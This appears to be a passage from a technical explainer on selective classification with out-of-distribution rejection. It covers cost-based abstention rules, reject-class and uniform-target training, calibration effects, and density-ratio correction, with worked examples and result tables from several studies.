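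Both quantities can be calculated from the output of a reject-class network. Let s_1 be the total probability of the ID classes and s_2 the largest probability among them. The largest class probability if the input is ID is s_2/s_1, and the ratio of outlier density to ID density is p_{K+1}/(λ · s_1), where λ is the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in training. For the output (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4) and an equal training mix, these are 0.5 and 0.67. After energy-margin training, MSP gives the first quantity and energy gives the second.

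Costs can be hard to state in common units. *SCOD* therefore replaces the cost of refusing an ID input with a target, such as accepting a share t = 0.95 of ID inputs. Its objective is to minimize

(1 − α) · (error rate on accepted ID inputs) + α · (share of outliers accepted)

where α sets the importance of outliers. The best score still has the form r + μ · g, now with μ = α · t/(1 − α), or 0.95 when α is 0.5. The engineer then sets the threshold on ID validation data to meet the target. Costs determine how the score weighs its two parts, ID data determine the threshold, and neither step requires knowing how common outliers will be.

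### Evidence for combining two scores

Franc and colleagues tested the weighted sum on an ImageNet classifier. They estimated r as 1 − MSP, and g with a separate logistic model trained on the classifier's features. The table gives the objective above with α = 0.5, averaged over target acceptance rates, as a percentage. Lower is better.

| Test outliers | MSP alone | Density ratio alone | Weighted sum |
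|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 14.14 | 6.10 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 14.04 | 8.05 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 11.22 | 4.35 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 11.75 | 4.48 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 14.00 | 7.37 |

Using both quantities cut the cost by a third to two thirds compared with the better single score. This is close to a best case, because the density-ratio model trained on images from the same collection as the test outliers. Combining MSP with existing scores that use no outliers gave far smaller gains. For example, ASH, a method that simplifies the network's internal activations, scored 19.04 on SSB-hard alone and 18.74 with MSP.

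The smaller classifiers in the 2023 paper also showed modest gains. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the error rate on accepted ID images was 0.68% with MSP, 0.67% with a nearest-neighbor score and 0.65% with the two combined. A better rule could remove few errors because that classifier made so few on the images it accepted.

Adding a bad second score can give worse results than using MSP alone. Narasimhan and colleagues combined MSP with each of two OOD scores for a CIFAR-100 classifier and measured a similar joint cost, averaged over abstention rates. When the test outliers were textures, MSP alone had a joint cost of 0.350. Adding a score based on the size of the feature vector lowered it to 0.241, but adding one based on the part of the features that ID data rarely use raised it to 0.461.

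### Ordinary mistakes after outlier training

Under the cost rule, a mistake on an ID input is another reason to abstain. Outlier training can make such mistakes harder to catch. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with and without the uniform-target loss, using 300,000 web images as outliers. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on ID test images that were accepted when the MSP threshold was set to accept 95% of correct ones.

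| Network | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, uniform-target | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, uniform-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 30.2% | 38.8% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet | 38.6% | 45.9% | 62.8% | 70.4% |

The loss made this measure worse in all six comparisons. AUROC for the same task fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-100. It barely changed for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, so their decline was mostly near the 95% threshold.

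Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to lower confidence on correct predictions and to features that cluster too tightly within each class. The ideal analysis suggests a further cause. Among ID inputs, c_max is the best score for catching mistakes, but uniform-target training lowers MSP for any input that resembles an outlier. With ten classes, a typical image with c_max = 0.70 and p(i|x) = 1 has an MSP of 0.70, while an unusual image with c_max = 0.95 and p(i|x) = 0.6 has an MSP of 0.61. The classifier would refuse the unusual image first, although it is more likely to label that one correctly.

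A plain reject class did not harm the ResNet110 in this way. The share of wrong predictions accepted fell from 43.3% to 40.0% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 66% on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.3% to 71.4%.

The group's own method, OpenMix, also uses a reject class but trains it on blends. It takes a weighted average of the pixels of an ID image and an outlier, and splits the label in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for the reject class. Training on these blends makes the network less confident on inputs between clear ID images and clear outliers, where many ID mistakes occur.

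With the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, OpenMix lowered the share of wrong predictions accepted from 30.2% to 22.1% and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%. Its benefit depended on the choice of target. With the ResNet110, 61.8% of wrong predictions were accepted when the outlier's part of each blend was assigned to a uniform target, compared with 39.6% when it was assigned to a reject class.

OpenMix is much weaker against outliers than the uniform-target loss. Averaged over six OOD test sets, the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 accepted 40.8% of outliers with plain training, 16.9% with OpenMix and 3.5% with the uniform-target loss.

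Which network makes fewer errors depends on how common outliers are. Suppose both networks mislabel 40 of every 1,000 ID images. OpenMix would accept about 9 of those mistakes and the uniform-target network about 16, but OpenMix would accept 13 more outliers out of every 100. Its advantage therefore disappears at around 50 outliers per 1,000 ID images, if both kinds of error are equally bad. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures use slightly different thresholds.

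### Calibration changes the threshold more than the ranking

Better calibration makes the cost rule more reliable, because the rule's threshold of 1 − c treats the score as a probability. But it does much less to improve the order in which the classifier refuses inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the quality of that order by comparing a classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but refuses all of its mistakes first.

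Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of inputs and answers only 80% of them. If it ranked every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, it would have 100% accuracy on the inputs it answers. If its actual accuracy on them is 92%, the selective-classification gap is 8 percentage points.

A strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves this gap unchanged, as it does AUROC and FPR95. Histogram binning can widen the gap because it replaces every score in a range with one value, and a threshold can't separate inputs with equal scores.

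Temperature scaling can change the order of MSP scores because it acts on the logits. The logits (2, 0, −10) and (2.8, 0, 0) give confidences of 0.88 and 0.89. Dividing the logits by T = 2 lowers the confidences to 0.73 and 0.67, which reverses the order. The second input has two competing classes, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both.

In practice these reversals made little difference. Rabanser and Papernot tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently reduced calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The gap widened as the researchers corrupted the test images more severely, and when they tested a cancer classifier on images from a new hospital.

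These networks were not trained on outliers, and all the test inputs came from known classes. The argument about increasing adjustments applies to any score, but the size of the effect after outlier training is still unknown.

### A language model with an OOD class

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested abstention with a reject class on text. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 7B to sort online comments into toxic, harmless and OOD. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, generated the training outliers. The ID comments came from Civil Comments, and the test outliers came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements for hate speech research.

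The three-way model only decided which inputs to drop, starting with those most likely to be OOD. A separate two-way model then labeled the rest as toxic or harmless. When the system dropped 20% of inputs, it removed 60% of the outliers. DICE, a score that ignores the less important weights in a network and uses no outlier data, removed 34%. Dropping inputs by energy barely reduced the error rate on the rest.

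The competing scores came from a model trained without outliers, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of training on outliers than about the effect of the reject class. In another test, the researchers trained a separate ID-versus-outlier detector on the same synthetic text, and it did about as well as the three-way model.

The three-way model also ranked inputs only by the probability of the OOD class, which corresponds to s_1. That score doesn't single out familiar comments that the classifier is likely to mislabel. A score that combined the two probabilities might have reduced errors further.

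Rejecting a fixed share of all inputs is different from accepting a fixed share of ID inputs. If 10% of inputs are outliers, a system that rejects 20% of all inputs must reject at least 11% of the ID inputs, even with a perfect detector.

### When the outliers change

A threshold that accepts few enough outliers of one kind may accept too many of another. With a 13-billion-parameter version of the model, Abbas and colleagues compared training on synthetic outliers with training on real outliers from the test collection, using thresholds that accepted 95% of ID inputs. On ToxiGen, the model accepted 12.7% of outliers after training on synthetic ones and 4.8% after training on real ones. For a classifier of harmful chatbot responses, tested on other categories of harm, the rates were 55.8% and 22.0%.

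More varied training outliers reduced this dependence. A model trained on synthetic versions of ToxiGen and of school mathematics problems rejected programming problems almost perfectly, even though it had not trained on any. But programming problems are very different from online comments, so they are easier to reject than an unfamiliar kind of comment would be.

A deployed classifier's abstention rate does not reliably reveal a change in the outliers. Suppose the threshold refuses 5% of ID inputs, and 10% of all inputs are outliers. If the classifier refuses 90% of the outliers, it abstains on 13.5% of inputs. If new outliers look more familiar and it refuses only 10% of them, it abstains on 5.5%, which looks normal because it is close to the 5% expected without outliers.

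An engineer can instead collect unlabeled inputs from the system in use and estimate the density ratio again. Both Narasimhan and colleagues and *SCOD* train a model to distinguish known ID data from such a mixture. If a share π of the mixture is ID, and R(x) is the density of x in the mixture divided by its density among ID data, then

g(x) = (R(x) − π) / (1 − π)

If 90% of the mixture is ID data (π = 0.9), an input that is 1.4 times as common in the mixture as in ID data (R = 1.4) has an outlier-to-ID density ratio of 5. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π by averaging R over inputs that are certain to be ID, since R should equal π for those inputs. *SCOD* learns π along with the detector. On SSB-hard, with a mixture that was half outliers, correcting for the ID images in the mixture lowered the average cost from 7.28 to 6.37.

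The correction is more sensitive to errors in R when outliers are rare. An error of 0.01 in R changes the estimated density ratio by 0.1 when π = 0.9, but by 1 when π = 0.99, which could be enough to reverse the decision to answer.
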